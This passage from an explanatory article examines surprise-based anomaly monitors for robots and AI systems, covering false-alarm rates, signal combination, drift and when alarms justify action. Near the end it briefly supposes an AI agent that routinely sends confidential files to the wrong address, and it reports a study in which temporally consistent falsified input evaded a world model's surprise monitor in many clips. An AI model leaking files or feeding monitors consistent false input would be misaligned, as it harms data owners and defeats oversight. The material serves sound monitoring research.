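To account for the vehicle's movement, the system measures how far each part of the image has shifted between frames and averages these shifts. The background usually fills most of the picture, so the average mainly reflects the vehicle's movement, not that of a passing fish. The predictor receives this average along with the features, so its forecast can include the change in view during a turn, and the system doesn't subtract a correction from the finished score.

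The system issues an alert when surprise peaks more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average over the last ten seconds. The motion correction reduced false alarms by 45.5 per cent on 178 minutes of video from oyster-restoration surveys in the North Sea.

That figure depends on how the researchers decided which alerts were false. Fifteen reviewers first marked events without seeing any alerts. They later judged clips around the alerts that fell outside the periods they had marked. The table uses only the events on which reviewers agreed in the first round.

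| Method | Marked events found | Alerts that matched a marked event |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with motion correction | 47.5% | 11.8% |
| Surprise without correction | 46.3% | 12.0% |
| Change since the previous frame | 48.2% | 11.3% |
| An alert every 12 seconds | 26.5% | 8.6% |

By this measure, the motion correction made almost no difference, and comparing successive frames worked about as well as forecasting. The share of confirmed alerts rose from 11.8 to 56.8 per cent when the researchers included clips that reviewers approved afterwards. People miss things in hours of murky video, so the blind marks probably understate the system's accuracy. But a reviewer who knows a clip was chosen for a reason may approve it too readily. Mixing in randomly chosen clips would show how much this matters.

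The published figures for data transmission imply at least five alerts a minute, more than two of them false even by the generous count. That rate may be acceptable when alerts only determine which video to transmit at the full frame rate, but it would be unworkable if every alert stopped the vehicle.

### One real change in 10,000 windows

Consider a monitor that detects 90 per cent of real changes and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary windows of data. If only one window in 10,000 contains a real change, the monitor raises more than 100 false alarms for each real detection. If it checks one window every second, the operator hears a false alarm about every 100 seconds. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009 per cent. To confirm a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor would have to be tested on about 33,000 independent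 ordinary windows without a false alarm.

Averaging surprise scores over time can help detect a change that lasts. Suppose a change raises the average score by one standard deviation. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a monitor that uses one window detects the change about 9 per cent of the time. Averaging 16 independent windows reduces random variation to a quarter and raises detection to about 95 per cent at the same false alarm rate.

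But neighbouring windows are rarely independent. If every pair of the 16 scores has a correlation of 0.2, averaging only halves the standard deviation, and detection reaches about 37 per cent. Averaging also delays the alarm and can hide a brief event, such as a single blow to a crane's payload.

A second signal can reduce false alarms further. The table assumes that each signal has the rates given above and that the two detect real changes independently.

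| Alarm rule | Real changes detected | False alarms per 10,000 windows | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Either of two signals, independent false alarms | 99% | 199 | 0.5% |
| Both signals, independent false alarms | 81% | 1 | 45% |
| Both signals, half of false alarms shared | 81% | 50 | 1.6% |

Requiring both signals makes a large difference only if they are rarely wrong at the same time. Two scores computed from the same camera may both rise in fog, which would remove most of the benefit.

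*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests a rule of this kind, which predicts a failure only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is unusually uncertain. The rule predicted 91 per cent of failures and raised false alarms much less often than a rule that required only one of these signals. The paper suggests using the one-signal rule, which is more sensitive, where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

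### Choosing what to store

A false alarm does much less harm when surprise only decides what to keep in memory. It wastes some storage, but nobody has to stop work or investigate. If the memory has a fixed size, the system can rank moments from the same recording and keep the most surprising ones, without an absolute threshold. Conditions that affect the whole recording, such as poor light, then largely cancel out, as they do in a paired test.

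In *Worth Remembering*, Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026) used surprise to choose which video clips a robot saves so that it can later answer questions about what it has seen. The surprise score measures how far the features of the latest video are from their recent average, relative to their usual variation. The system saved about 1.3 short clips a minute, or 1.7 per cent of all frames. Its answers had an accuracy of 0.796, compared with 0.761 when it saved the same number of clips at regular or random times, and 0.711 without any clips.

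Surprise therefore added 3.5 percentage points beyond the benefit of having clips at all. But when the system saved clips at regular or random times, it answered questions about when something happened less accurately than with no clips, perhaps because the extra images made the relevant ones harder to find.

*Dreamcatcher* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA 2's forecasts to choose which parts of a video to keep in memory. The system processes the video once, before any questions are given, and gradually discards patches of older images, keeping those with the highest prediction error. In a video of someone chopping vegetables, the knife changes many pixels but moves predictably, so a small unexpected detail may be more worth keeping.

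This method scored 76.4 per cent on a test of video understanding when one language model answered the questions, compared with 72.0 for keeping the patches that had changed most since the previous frame and 68.3 for keeping random patches. Across three storage limits, selecting patches by prediction error scored 3.9 to 4.5 points higher than selecting them by frame-to-frame change, though the gain was smaller with a larger language model.

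He and colleagues also reserve part of the memory for a varied selection of patches, however predictable they are. This limits the damage when surprise is a poor guide to what will matter later, but the system still cannot recover details it has deleted.

### Noise that stays surprising

Researchers who build curiosity-driven agents often reward them for visiting places that the agents' models predict badly, because those places should offer something to learn. Such an agent may indefinitely watch a television showing random static, which is called the noisy-television problem. A monitor based on raw prediction error can likewise keep flagging random noise, and an operator who raises the threshold to silence it will miss real changes.

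Gorlo and colleagues give the example of leaves rustling in the wind. They use V-JEPA 2's features, which can leave out such details. AWARE's scaled error is another remedy, because a model that predicts large errors can divide the actual error by a large standard deviation.

Both remedies make a monitor less sensitive to real changes that resemble noise, as any method of ignoring noise must. Features that leave out rustling leaves may also leave out a wisp of smoke. If wind makes a crane's payload harder to predict, a fault must push the payload further off course before the scaled error triggers an alarm.

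### Slow drift and monitors that adapt

DINO-Explorer compares the current surprise score with its average over the last ten seconds. This prevents a permanently murky stretch of water from causing constant alerts, but a slow enough change will never stand out. Suppose that, apart from random variation, the score rises by 0.01 standard deviations a second. A fixed threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the starting level would trigger after about four minutes. But the score would stay only about 0.05 standard deviations above its ten-second average, even after ten minutes, when it would have risen by 6 standard deviations.

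A monitor can also learn to expect the change itself. DINO-Explorer adjusts its predictor at every step to reduce the latest surprise. This is sensible for exploration, since a reef is no longer new after several minutes. It is dangerous for fault detection, though, because the predictor may learn how things look through a slowly fouling lens and treat that view as normal. The infants who repeatedly saw an object dug up in the wrong place also stopped reacting to where it appeared, although the reason may be different.

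A fixed reference set avoids this but causes false alarms when normal conditions change. Beddow and colleagues expect this problem if, for example, a mobile robot moves onto different ground, and they suggest updating the reference set from time to time. But an update could include data from a faulty machine, and the monitor would then treat the fault as normal. A safer design would keep the old reference set alongside the new one until a person or an independent test confirmed that the machine was healthy.

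### Harmful events that look ordinary

Even a perfect forecast of normal behaviour would not show whether that behaviour is safe. If one of a crane's motors was already weak during the ten reference runs, the monitor treats that weakness as normal. Likewise, an AI agent that regularly sends confidential files to the wrong address may become easier to predict with every message.

Banerjee and Raju separate surprise from risk in CENTRY, their proposed framework for monitoring deployed AI systems. They write that "Surprise is not itself a risk label", because an unexpected event can be harmless and a harmful one can be statistically ordinary. In their design, high surprise can prompt further investigation, but separate estimates of risk determine whether to restrict the system. Those estimates need their own evidence, such as audits, incident reports and controlled tests. They support the design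 with mathematical proofs and a worked example, so its performance in practice is still unknown.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel's surprise score at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The score flagged abrupt falsified input in every clip, but it flagged falsified input that stayed consistent over time in only 42 to 59 per cent of clips.

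### When an alarm is worth acting on

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the cost of responding as well as the monitor's accuracy. Responding is worthwhile on average when

share of alarms that are real × loss avoided > cost of responding

With one signal in the example above, responding would be justified only if it avoided a loss about 112 times as large as the loss it caused. With two signals whose false alarms are independent, the avoided loss would need to be only a little over twice as large. A ten-second pause to check a camera might be justified by one signal, but shutting down a port for an afternoon probably would not be.

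The evidence best supports trusting surprise in a narrow domain where engineers know what normal behaviour looks like and have recorded enough of it to calibrate a threshold. Of the systems here, the crane comes closest, because it is a single machine with a limited range of movements and a reference set from its own normal operation. Its operators would still need to measure the false alarm rate over long periods of ordinary work and recalibrate after any change in load, lighting or equipment.

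Outside such a domain, a threshold may respond to the wrong thing, as V-JEPA 2's did with the falling sphere. Low probability can be just as misleading, as it was with the photographs of house numbers. The action an alarm triggers must also do little harm if the alarm is false. Saving an extra clip or asking a person to look usually meets that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway does not, because it can cause an accident.
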